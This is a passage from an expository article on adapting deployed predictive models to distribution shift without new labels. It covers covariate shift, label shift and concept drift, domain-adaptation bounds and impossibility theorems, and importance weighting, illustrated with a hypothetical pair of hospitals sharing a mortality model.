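# Adapting deployed predictive models to changed data without new labels

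## Changed data, missing labels and the available remedies

A predictive model takes the recorded facts of a case, its inputs, and estimates something not yet known about it, the outcome. For example, a bank may use an application form to predict whether a borrower will default, and a spam filter may use the text of an email to predict whether the recipient wants it. Developers fit such a model to past cases with known outcomes, called labels. Textbook methods assume that the cases a model is used on come from the same statistical distribution as the labelled cases it was fitted to. This assumption often fails, for example when the model is used in another country, the population ages, or a laboratory buys new instruments. The accuracy that the developers measured at the start then no longer describes the model's accuracy in use.

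The most obvious remedy is to retrain the model on labelled cases from the new setting, but this is often impossible because the true outcomes there are still unknown. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have therefore developed ways to adapt a model using unlabelled data, labels from elsewhere, or labels that arrive late. They call the setting that supplied the labelled training data the source and the setting where the model is deployed the target. In the target, the inputs are available at prediction time but the labels are not.

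*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) starts with a hypothetical case, expanded here because it illustrates most of the subject's difficulties. A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, works well at the hospital that built it and badly at another. Investigators notice that the inputs differ between the two sites and apply a standard statistical correction, but it helps little. The cause is the monitoring equipment, which records the same patient differently at each site.

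Suppose hospital A has trained a risk model on several years of its own admissions. The model uses each patient's age, vital signs and blood tests on the day of admission to predict whether the patient will die within fourteen days. Hospital B then installs the model, making A the source and B the target. Staff at B have the inputs within hours, but they cannot count a patient as a survivor until fourteen days have passed.

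### Three ways for the data to change

Write x for the inputs, y for the outcome and p(x, y) for their joint distribution, that is, the probability of meeting a case with those inputs and that outcome together. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, p(x, y), can be factored in two ways. The first, p(x)p(y|x), multiplies the probability that a patient has certain inputs by the chance that a patient with those inputs dies. The second, p(y)p(x|y), multiplies the share of patients who die by the probability of those inputs among patients who die. The data have shifted when the source distribution, p_S(x, y), differs from the target distribution, p_T(x, y). The named types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

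Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model uses a person's recent smoking habits to predict their risk of lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban then changes how much people smoke, but the risk associated with any given habit stays the same. The equivalent at hospital B would be an older population in which an 80-year-old with given test results faces the same risk as a similar patient at hospital A.

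Label shift is a change in the class frequencies p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes more common over the winter, but the people who have it show the same symptoms as before. Suppose that at both hospitals, 60% of patients who die have low blood pressure on admission, against 10% of those who survive. If 5% of all patients die at hospital A, a patient with low blood pressure there has a 24% chance of dying. If 10% die at hospital B, the same finding means a 40% chance. Label shift therefore changes p(y|x), but only through the class frequencies, so anyone who knows the new frequencies can calculate the new risks.

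Concept drift is a change in the relation p(y|x) itself that new class frequencies do not explain, so the same input now calls for a different prediction. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of American names for soft drinks, which vary by region, so the right word for the same drink depends on where one orders it. In medicine, Butler and colleagues describe how the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ failure, which changed which patients counted as septic. The monitors in their hypothetical case are another example. If B's devices read oxygen saturation two points higher than A's, a patient recorded at 94% at B would have been recorded at 92% at A, and A's model predicts too low a risk for that patient.

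Which factor stays the same depends largely on the direction of causation. The textbook chapter recommends assuming covariate shift where the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms. The fourteen-day model fits neither description neatly, because the illness a patient arrives with causes both the low blood pressure and the later death. The records may capture that illness only in part.

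That is one reason why real shifts tend to be mixtures. Suppose B admits frailer patients and neither hospital records frailty. Ages and test results at B then differ from those at A, more patients die, and patients at B face a higher risk than patients at A with identical records, all because of one unrecorded change. Published opinion on how common these mixtures are has changed, at least in emphasis. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, held that combined changes in p(x) and p(y|x) were rarer than the pure types and, at the time, impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues call joint shifts "more common than not" in healthcare. The later judgement seems safer for hospitals, where patients, equipment and treatment habits all differ from site to site. The pure types are still useful because each remedy assumes that some part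 of the joint distribution stays fixed, and some such assumption is unavoidable when the target data are unlabelled.

### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary developed largely independently in several fields. Tasche (2023) traces work on label shift, earlier called prior probability shift, to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck. In 1979 the economist James Heckman published his correction for samples that systematically exclude part of the population. The term "concept drift" comes from research on learning from data that change over time, and the journal *Machine Learning* had published a special issue on it by 1998. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000, in a paper on weighting the training data to correct for it.

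The 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop at the 2006 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, provided the general term "dataset shift" for any difference in the joint distribution between training and use. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardize the terminology and noted that the book did not mention concept drift. They also found the same phenomenon under names such as "changing environments" and "fracture points", and one published definition of covariate shift in which p(y|x) changes, although the usual definition requires it to stay the same.

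Efforts to standardize the terminology have only partly succeeded. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) use "concept shift" mainly for new classes that were absent from training, as when a model trained on dogs and cats is shown a fox. When comparing papers, it helps to check the formula each one gives for a term.

### Why the labels are missing

In many applications the outcome lies in the future. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, a collection of public datasets on credit default, point out that a lender's model can train only on loans that have matured, months or years after the lender made them, and that it starts with no labels. The delay can be part of the definition of the outcome. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), which uses data from the lender Nykredit,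 a borrower counts as defaulting if any of the default criteria apply within the next twelve months. The lender can therefore identify a default during the year, but it can label a borrower as not defaulting only after the twelve months are over.

The fourteen-day model's early labels are skewed in the same way. A death on the third day is labelled that day, while survivors can't be labelled until the two weeks are over, so the first labels to arrive include too many deaths. Liashkov and colleagues describe a similar distortion in loan data. If an analyst keeps only loans that have reached a final status, early defaults and early repayments are over-represented among the most recent loans.

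In other cases the outcome already exists but is expensive to determine, as when a radiologist has to read a scan or a laboratory has to measure the protein that indicates a heart attack. Asking experts about only a few well-chosen cases lowers the cost, but Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, warn that an expert may answer too slowly, and that the data may have drifted away from those cases by then. Survey responses can also be hard to obtain. Bickel, in a thesis on training and test data that differ, mentions people who cannot be reached or never return the questionnaire.

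The most difficult case is when a decision hides the outcome. If a lender refuses an applicant, it can't observe whether that person would have repaid the loan. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a microlending company whose loan officers decided on applications. He could check the model against repayment records when it would have refused a loan the officers approved, but not when it would have approved a loan they refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term D'Amour credits to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. In credit scoring, attempts to fill in the missing outcomes are called reject inference.

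Labels can be missing for most of the data. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The bank knows only what the other 5,780 applicants wrote on the form. They are not a random sample of all applicants, because the bank rejected the people it thought most likely to default.

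In a hospital, a decision more often changes the outcome than hides it. If the model flags a patient at B and the staff intervene and save her, the record will show that she survived. That label reflects her outcome with treatment, so a model retrained on it may underestimate the risk for similar patients.

Whether a label is late or will never arrive matters for everything that follows. Label delay, which Gomes and colleagues call verification latency, is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its true outcome. They write it as the difference between two time stamps, T(y) − T(x), and treat an unlabelled case as having an infinite delay. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes finite delays that are constant, like the fourteen days at hospital B, from those that are random, like the time until a fraud is discovered.

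If labels arrive after a finite delay, a model's owners can score its old predictions and train on the outcomes, though always somewhat behind events. They can do neither when the delay is infinite, meaning the labels never arrive. Gomes and colleagues observe that when a data stream has labels only at the beginning, there is no confident way to verify the model's accuracy as it runs. A single deployment may include both cases. For example, a lender eventually gets labels for the applicants it accepts but never for those it refuses. At B, patients who transfer to another hospital in the first week may drop out of the records permanently.

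### The remedies and the facts that decide between them

A model trained on labeled source data can always be applied to the target data unchanged. This source-only model is the baseline that any remedy has to beat.

Unsupervised domain adaptation combines labelled source data, or a model trained on them, with unlabelled target inputs. It can give more weight to source cases that resemble target cases, train the model on features that look similar in both settings, or use the model's own predictions on target inputs as provisional labels.

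Fine-tuning on proxy data means training the model further on labelled data that stand in for the missing data. Hospital B might borrow records from a similar hospital nearby, or use a substitute outcome that it learns sooner, such as transfer to intensive care within a day. Bickel notes that data from similar distributions are often cheap where data from the target are scarce or very expensive. However, the substitute may measure something other than the intended outcome. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, cites the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the need for care, and identifies labels made from proxy variables as a possible source of bias.

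Continual retraining waits for the true outcomes and trains the model again, or updates it, as each batch comes in.

Four facts about a deployment narrow the choice of method, and its owners can usually establish them before comparing algorithms. One is whether they may keep the source data. Hospital A may be allowed to share a finished model but not the patient records used to train it. This rules out methods that retrain on those records and leaves those that need only the model.

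Another question is whether anyone can collect target inputs before the model is used. Tamang and colleagues classify related research fields by their access to target data: transfer learning uses labelled target data, domain adaptation uses unlabelled target data, and domain generalisation uses none. If B has last year's admissions on file, its staff can adapt the model before using it on patients. A clinic that opens next month has no such records, so it can adapt the model only while the model is in use, through test-time adaptation, which updates a model from the unlabelled inputs on which it is currently making predictions.

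The choice of remedy also depends on whether labels arrive and how long they take. A hospital that gets labels after two weeks, and whose patients change slowly, can seriously consider retraining. A lender that makes three-year loans may find that the economy has changed before its first cohort of loans matures, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The last is whether the model may change while it is in use. Butler and colleagues separate adaptive solutions, which use data from the deployment to adjust some or all of a model's parameters, from non-adaptive ones, which receive no updates. Updating takes computing power, memory and time that a site may not have. It can also conflict with privacy law such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, because a retrained model might memorise personal information about the patients in its training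 data. If the model is locked, meaning that nobody updates its parameters, B can use neither test-time adaptation nor continual retraining. B must then do any adaptation before the model goes live, using the inputs and proxy labels available by that date.

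## What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal

An adaptation method that uses no target labels needs information about the outcomes that the target inputs alone cannot supply. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a simple example, in which a classifier has learned to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. In the target data, the distribution of pictures is the same, p_T(x) = p_S(x), but the cat and dog labels are swapped, so p_T(y|x) = 1 − p_S(y|x). A model that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time. Its inputs, predictions and stated confidence have not changed, so nobody could detect the shift from those alone.

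A complete reversal is far-fetched, but milder changes are plausible. Patients with low blood pressure at hospital A had a 24% risk of dying within fourteen days. If hospital B has a treatment that halves this risk, the right prediction there is 12%, yet B's admission records could look exactly like A's. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that domain adaptation is impossible without assumptions, and that strict conditions such as covariate shift or label shift make principled algorithms possible.

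### One alarm rate, two explanations

Often the inputs change, and the model's predictions change with them. This is evidence of a shift, but usually more than one kind of shift could explain it. Suppose hospital A has another model, which flags patients who may have sepsis. It flags 80% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and 10% of those without it (its false-positive rate). At A, 10% of patients have sepsis, so the model flags 17% of all patients. At hospital B, it flags 24%.

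Two different explanations could produce the 24%. Sepsis may be twice as common at B, with the model's error rates unchanged. Or sepsis may be no more common, but something at B, such as a laboratory test that reads high, may have raised the false-positive rate to 17.8%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | B, if sepsis is twice as common | B, if false alarms have risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 200 | 100 |
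| Flagged, with sepsis | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 90 | 80 | 160 |
| All flagged | 170 | 240 | 240 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 47% | 67% | 33% |

The two explanations call for different repairs. If sepsis is more common, B should raise the model's risk estimates and take each flag more seriously than A did. If the laboratory test reads high, B should correct the test, or raise the threshold for a flag until the test is corrected. If B raises the risk estimates when the test is at fault, it will get even more false alarms.

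The algebra shows where the ambiguity comes from. Write π for the share of patients with sepsis, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. Then

share flagged = s π + f (1 − π)

This is one equation with three unknowns. Even if the sensitivity stays at 80%, a flag rate of 24% fits any prevalence from zero (with a false-positive rate of 24%) to 30% (with no false positives). The flag rate does rule out some explanations, such as a rise in sensitivity alone, which could not have lifted it above 19%. Under label shift, s and f keep their old values, so the equation gives a prevalence of 20%. The methods for correcting class frequencies extend this calculation to many classes.

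The full distribution of B's inputs is more informative than the flag rate. If label shift holds, B's records must look like a mixture, in some proportion, of records from A's septic and non-septic patients. If no mixture fits, label shift doesn't hold, but a good fit doesn't show that it does, because the reversed cats and dogs would also fit perfectly.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how far a model's accuracy in the source can vouch for its accuracy in the target. They consider predictions with two possible values and a fixed class of models, such as all models that apply a cutoff to a weighted sum of the inputs. For every model h in the class,

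target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The source error is the share of source cases that h gets wrong, which anyone with labelled source data can estimate.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how well the model class can tell the two input distributions apart. To define it, take any two models in the class and find how often they disagree in the source and how often in the target. Twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of models, is d. It runs from 0 to 2 and involves no labels. To estimate it, an analyst pools the inputs from both settings, trains a classifier to say which setting each came from, and computes

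d = 2 (1 − share of source cases misplaced − share of target cases misplaced)

If the best such classifier misplaces 30% of A's patients and 30% of B's, d is 0.8. A model with a 10% error at A is then guaranteed an error of at most 50% plus λ at B, which is too weak a guarantee to be much use. The classifier that separates the settings must mark where two models in the class disagree. Finding the best one is usually computationally intractable, so analysts use an approximation, and a poor approximation makes the settings look more alike than they are. The value of d also depends on the model class. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) shows a pair of samples that a linear classifier cannot separate but a non-linear one separates fairly well.

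The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the class reaches on the two settings:

λ = min over h of [source error(h) + target error(h)]

If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both the source and the target, so we cannot expect training on the source to produce a good model for the target.

The proof shows why all three terms appear. Let h* be the model that achieves λ. Wherever h is wrong in the target, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree, so h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most ½ d, by the definition of d. The models can disagree in the source only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. Estimating d from finite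 samples adds a correction that shrinks as the samples grow and is larger for more flexible model classes.

Nobody can compute λ without target labels, because one of the two errors it adds together is an error rate in the target. Redko and colleagues call it the "nonestimable term". In the cats and dogs example, the two measurable terms are small, since the source error is 5% and d is zero. But every model that is right about a picture in the source is wrong about it in the target, so its two errors add up to 1, which makes λ 1 and the bound true but useless. More generally, any two explanations that fit the same unlabelled data agree on the first two terms and can differ only in λ. Methods that train features to look alike in both settings are also at risk, because they reduce d while λ may grow unobserved.

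The bound holds for a model trained on source data alone, so Ben-David (2012), in the slides for the talk *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, described such results as indicating "When is domain adaptation not needed?" They leave open whether an algorithm that uses the target inputs to choose a model could succeed without a small d or a small λ.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift with either a small divergence or a small λ is not enough for any algorithm to guarantee success. In both cases, there are source and target inputs such that, for any algorithm and any amount of data, some possible set of target labels gives the algorithm at least an even chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

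The construction for small divergence can be illustrated with a model that predicts death by applying a cutoff to a single laboratory reading. Suppose all of A's patients have odd readings and all of B's have even ones, spread over the same range. Any interval then contains nearly the same share of each hospital's patients, so no cutoff separates the hospitals well and d is close to zero. All of A's patients survive, while B's may all survive or all die. Covariate shift holds either way, because no reading occurs at both hospitals and the risk at a given reading therefore cannot differ between them. An algorithm receives the same data in both cases. If it predicts death for 30% of B's patients, it is wrong about 30% of them if they all survive and 70% if they all die. Whatever it predicts, the two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

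As an example with small λ, suppose A's readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Patients at A with readings between 70 and 90 die, and the rest survive. The available models predict survival below some cutoff and death above it. All of B's patients have readings between 90 and 100, interleaved with A's so that no reading occurs at both. If B's patients all survive, a model that predicts survival for everyone makes no mistakes at B and is wrong about 20% of patients at A. If they all die, a model with a cutoff at 70 makes no mistakes at B and is wrong about 10% of patients at A. Narrower bands make these errors arbitrarily small. A good joint model therefore exists in either case, but the two cases need different models, and the data don't show which one to use.

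Ben-David and colleagues use nearly the same example, without the interleaving, to argue against the popular method of giving more weight to source cases that resemble target cases. Reweighting concentrates on A's patients above 90, who survived, and so predicts survival for everyone at B. The source-only model makes the fewest mistakes at A with a cutoff at 70, which leads it to predict death for everyone at B. Reweighting therefore corrects every prediction at B if the patients there survive, but makes every correct prediction wrong if they die, which would violate covariate shift. An analyst with A's labelled data and B's inputs would see the same data in both cases.

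Covariate shift, taken literally, concerns only identical inputs. It therefore does not rule out the interleaved readings, even though patients with readings of 93 and 94 rarely have opposite outcomes. When a record contains an exact age and a dozen laboratory values, hardly any two patients have identical inputs, so the assumption supports almost no inference from one hospital to the other. Support overlap does not solve the problem by itself, because the constructions still work if every missing reading has some tiny probability of occurring.

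A small d and a small λ together guarantee that a source-trained model comes close to the best in its class. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition and is redundant when both hold. Adaptation can still succeed without this guarantee, even when d or λ is large. In the reweighting example where B's patients die, d is large because the two sets of inputs are easy to tell apart, yet the source-only model is perfect.

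### How many unlabelled cases it takes

More restrictive assumptions can make the problem solvable in principle and still leave it out of reach in practice. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume covariate shift and a good deal more. Every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target, and the analyst knows a very simple class of models that contains a perfect one for the target. Even so, for N possible inputs there is such a class for which no algorithm can reach an error rate of ε with a failure probability of δ if the source and target samples together number fewer than

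√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N)

A record of 40 yes-or-no facts has about 1.1 trillion possible values. With ε and δ both at 10%, the formula requires about 812,000 patients for such records, and about 830 million for records of 60 facts. This result applies to the worst class of models for each N, and other simple classes may need far fewer patients.

The same paper also shows that, in certain settings, most of the cases can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are often easy to obtain, and no more labelled source cases are needed than in ordinary learning. Unlabelled data can also be indispensable. Redko and colleagues report a theorem whose simplest case resembles the following example. Patients with low or high temperatures are in danger, while those with normal temperatures are safe. A model with a single cutoff can identify only one of the two dangerous groups. If B admits patients with low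 and normal temperatures, the cutoff should fall between low and normal. If it admits patients with normal and high temperatures, the cutoff should fall between normal and high. A few of B's unlabelled records can show which cutoff to use, whereas no amount of labelled data from A can. The danger at each temperature is already known, and B's records show which mistakes would affect its patients.

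### Arguments for an assumption

The usual reply to the impossibility theorems is that they concern worst cases, since they require an algorithm to succeed on every labelling the assumptions permit, including ones no clinician would believe. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, explain that an assumption restricts the problem to settings where it holds, which often permits a tighter bound on the error in those settings.

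Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, make this reply mathematical. They still assume covariate shift, but they put a probability distribution over the possible combinations of source inputs, target inputs and labelling rule, and judge an algorithm by its average error over that distribution. The best algorithm updates these probabilities on the observed data and predicts the most probable label for each target input. They measure the remaining uncertainty by the average entropy of the target labels and prove that it sets a lower limit on any algorithm's error. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome.

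In the example of odd and even readings, an analyst who thinks both labellings equally likely is left with 1 bit of uncertainty per patient and an unavoidable average error of 50%. One who is 99% sure that patients with neighbouring readings have the same outcome is left with 0.08 bits and an error of 1%. Both analysts have the same data, so the improvement comes entirely from prior belief and is only as reliable as the grounds for that belief. Prior belief also determines how to interpret the flag rate of 24%. An analyst who considers the two explanations equally likely should give a flagged patient a 50% chance of having sepsis, while one who is 90% confident in the doubled prevalence should give 63%. A further thousand patients flagged at the same rate would not change either figure.

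The best basis for assuming a particular kind of shift is usually a causal account of what changed between the two settings and what that change could have affected. Suppose two hospitals differ only in which patients they admit. If ambulance crews choose between them by age and vital signs, and the model has both as inputs, the result is covariate shift, because the choice of hospital is unrelated to who will die among patients with the same record. This argument fails if the crews also consider how frail a patient looks and nobody records it. Selection by outcome leads to label shift instead. For example, a study that recruits fixed numbers of people with and without a disease changes p(y) but leaves p(x|y) unchanged, as long as it picks at random within each group.

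Understanding why the data changed can also rule out a repair. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Samples from healthy older men were hard to get, so it collected blood from university students. The sick and healthy groups then differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else. According to the chapter, conventional methods were unlikely to correct this. Reweighting could not help because the data included no healthy older men to give more weight to. Kouw and Loog describe a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner, whose images differ from those of other scanners because of its calibration, vendor and settings. Changing the assumed frequency of disease would be a mistake, because the patients' tissue is no different. The hospital needs a correspondence between the old images and the new ones.

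Ben-David and colleagues asked for assumptions of this kind. They wanted an assumption to be precise enough for mathematics, strong enough for a guarantee, and possible for a domain expert to judge, and they thought very few assumptions then in use met all three requirements. A doctor at B cannot judge λ, but she can find out whether the laboratory changed its test in the week the alarms increased, whether stored blood samples give the same result on the old equipment, and whether neighbouring hospitals are also seeing more sepsis. Such evidence can still mislead, because two things may have changed in the same month. A prevalence of 15% with a false-positive rate of 14.1% also produces a flag rate of 24%.

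### What each assumption buys

The covariate shift assumption becomes useful when it is combined with another assumption that connects the source to the target. One such assumption limits how rare any target input may be in the source. Ben-David notes that if every input is at least half as common at A as at B, a model's error at B is at most twice its error at A. This bound is valuable for a model that is nearly perfect at A. No model perfectly predicts deaths within fourteen days, however, and a 20% error at A would guarantee only that the error at B is at most 40%. If some inputs were five times rarer at A than at B, the bound would rise to 100% and guarantee nothing.

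Another possible assumption is smoothness, which means that similar patients mostly have similar risks and that few patients lie near the boundaries between high and low risk. An algorithm can then give each target patient the label of the most similar source patient, and Ben-David presents a bound on its error. The bound weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. With nine inputs, halving the part that depends on sample size requires 1,024 times as many source cases.

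An analyst may instead assume that the model has the right mathematical form, so that one setting of its parameters gives the true p(y|x) everywhere. In lecture notes, Tian (2024) presents a theorem showing that, under this assumption, ordinary fitting to source data adapts to covariate shift without reweighting. The extra error in the target is inversely proportional to the number of source cases, but it is larger if the target depends on parameters that the source data provide little information about.

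Under label shift, the only unknowns are the class frequencies, which add up to 1, so a single flag rate was enough to find the prevalence of sepsis. The estimate also requires a model that was reasonably accurate to begin with and a target with no classes absent from the source.

Concept drift in general allows no such reduction. According to *Environment and Distribution Shift*, there is little alternative to collecting new labels and training again when the meaning of the labels changes abruptly. But an error with a specific, known cause can sometimes be corrected without new labels. Technicians could find the two-point difference between A's and B's oxygen monitors by connecting both to the same twenty patients, then subtract two points from B's readings. This would remove that source of error without anyone having to wait fourteen days to learn who survived.

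## Reweighting the training data and correcting class frequencies

If patients with the same record face the same risk at both hospitals, hospital A's labelled data contain much of what hospital B needs, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by making some source cases count more during training and others less. The importance weight of a case with inputs x is

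w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

so a kind of patient who is three times as common at B as at A counts three times.

### Why weighting works under covariate shift

Write ℓ(h(x), y) for the loss of a model h on one case, for example 1 if its prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The model's expected loss at B, summed over all possible inputs and outcomes, is

target loss = Σ p_T(x) p_T(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

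Under covariate shift, p_T(y|x) equals p_S(y|x). By the definition of the weight, p_T(x) also equals w(x) p_S(x), as long as p_S(x) is not zero. Substituting both gives

target loss = Σ p_S(x) p_S(y|x) w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)

The right-hand side is the average over source cases of the loss multiplied by the weight. Anyone with A's labelled records and the weights can estimate it, and the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples. An algorithm adapts a model by minimising this weighted average instead of the ordinary one.

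Suppose A has 1,000 labelled patients, of whom 90% are young and 10% old, while B's patients are half young and half old.

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at A | 900 | 100 |
| Share at A | 90% | 10% |
| Share at B | 50% | 50% |
| Weight per patient | 0.56 | 5 |
| Total weight | 500 | 500 |

If a model is wrong about 10% of young patients and 30% of old ones at both A and B, its error is 12% at A, where 10% of patients are old. Weighting A's patients to match the age mix at B, where half are old, gives an error of 20%, which is also the model's error at B.

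The weighted estimate is less precise than its 1,000 patients suggest, because half of the total weight rests on 100 people. Statisticians measure the loss of precision by the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The weighted average is about as reliable as a plain average over 360 patients from B, provided that losses vary about equally in the two age groups. If only 10 of A's patients were old, their weight would be 50 and the effective sample size about 40. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that a model trained without weights, though biased, may then be preferable to a weighted one that is unbiased but highly variable. Capping the weights reduces the variability but introduces some bias. With a cap of 2, the effective sample size in the original example rises from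 360 to about 720, but old patients carry only 29% of the total weight and the estimated error falls to 16%, four points too low.

### Estimating the weights

Real records have many inputs, and nobody knows p_T(x) or p_S(x). The usual methods estimate the ratio of the two distributions directly, because estimating each one separately and then dividing can amplify the errors in both (Alsulaimawi, 2026, *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*).

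One way is to pool the inputs from both hospitals and train a classifier to predict which hospital each patient came from. If c(x) is the predicted probability that a patient came from B, and the pool contains n_S patients from A and n_T from B, then

w(x) = (n_S / n_T) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

With 1,000 patients from each hospital, the pool contains 100 old patients from A and 500 from B. The classifier should therefore give an old patient an 83% probability of coming from B, which produces the weight of 5. Lipton and colleagues object that weights estimated this way are not guaranteed to be correct. The formula is exact when the classifier's probabilities are, but when a probability is close to 100%, a small error in it changes the weight greatly. A probability of 98% gives a weight of 49, while 99% gives 99.

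Kernel mean matching avoids the classifier. It converts each patient's inputs into a long list of features and chooses the weights that bring the source averages of those features as close as possible to the target averages:

minimise ‖ (1/n_S) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − (1/n_T) Σ φ(x′_j) ‖²

Here φ(x) is the list of features, x_i are the source inputs and x′_j are the target inputs. The calculation needs a table with an entry for every pair of source cases, so it becomes slow for large datasets. Lipton and colleagues tested a version for label shift and could run it on at most about 8,000 cases.

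The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) represents w(x) as a sum of simple functions with non-negative coefficients. The coefficients are set to maximize the average of log w(x) over the target inputs while keeping the average weight over the source inputs at 1. All three methods can recover the weights of 0.56 and 5 when there are only two age groups, but their estimates may differ with dozens of continuous inputs because each method smooths the data differently.

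Leaving out inputs that have no bearing on the outcome keeps the weights moderate. If hospitals A and B number their wards differently, for example, a classifier can identify the hospital from the ward number alone and will assign extreme weights, even though the numbering has nothing to do with patients' risk.

### Patients whom the source lacks

The derivation divided by p_S(x), so it requires support overlap, meaning that every kind of input found in the target must also occur in the source. Suppose A admits nobody over 80, while 20% of B's patients are over 80. Reweighting A's data cannot make up for these missing patients. If the model is wrong about 10% of B's younger patients and 40% of those over 80, its true error at B is 16%. The weighted estimate will be about 10%, because methods that fix the average weight at 1 spread the missing patients' share of the weight over everyone else.

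Unlike a change in risk, this failure can be detected from the inputs. An analyst can list B's patients whom the classifier places at B with near certainty and check whether A has similar patients. If A has none, B can restrict the model to patients whom A's data cover, or collect labels for the rest.

To find out whether p(y|x) has changed, B needs outcomes or knowledge of how the hospitals differ. Suppose 4% of A's patients over 70 with normal test results died within fourteen days. If 45 of the first 500 such patients at B (9%) die within the same period, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the covariate shift assumption has probably failed. B should count only patients admitted at least fourteen days earlier, because deaths are recorded before survivals and including newer patients would inflate the death rate.

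### Models that take little notice of the weights

Weights matter most when a model cannot fit all of its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. The weights determine where the line fits well and where it fits badly. A model flexible enough to fit young and old patients separately avoids this trade-off. This agrees with Tian's theorem that a model of the right mathematical form needs no reweighting under covariate shift.

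Byrd and Lipton found that deep neural networks can behave like the flexible model. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, networks without regularisation (penalties or other methods that limit fitting) labelled similar shares of the test pictures as dogs, whatever the weights. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test pictures on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed on 78%.

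The explanation comes from the theory of simpler, linear models. When a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, prolonged training moves it towards the position that leaves the widest margin between them. That position depends on where the training cases lie, not on their weights. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, restored some of the weights' effect because it stops training from reaching this limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Removing cases from one class did change the networks' predictions, so Byrd and Lipton suggest subsampling as an alternative for large datasets. In the hospital example, matching B's age mix this way would mean keeping all 100 old patients but discarding 800 of the 900 young ones.

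Later work supports the main finding and helps explain it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) derives the fading effect mathematically from the way gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, approaches a wide-margin solution. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training stops after a finite number of steps, the benefit depends on how the weights affect the margin and how well they balance source and target. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found a strong early effect that disappeared as training continued.

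Weighting may still be useful for neural networks despite these results. Byrd and Lipton weighted cases by class, not by their inputs, and many networks stop training long before the effect of the weights disappears. The language model BERT usually needs three or four passes through a new dataset, whereas in their experiment the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 to settle. A team that weights a network's training data should therefore check that the weights have changed its predictions. Even if they have not, the weighted estimate of the finished model's error remains valid, and the same weights can help construct prediction sets, which list the plausible outcomes for a case.

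### Estimating class frequencies from predictions

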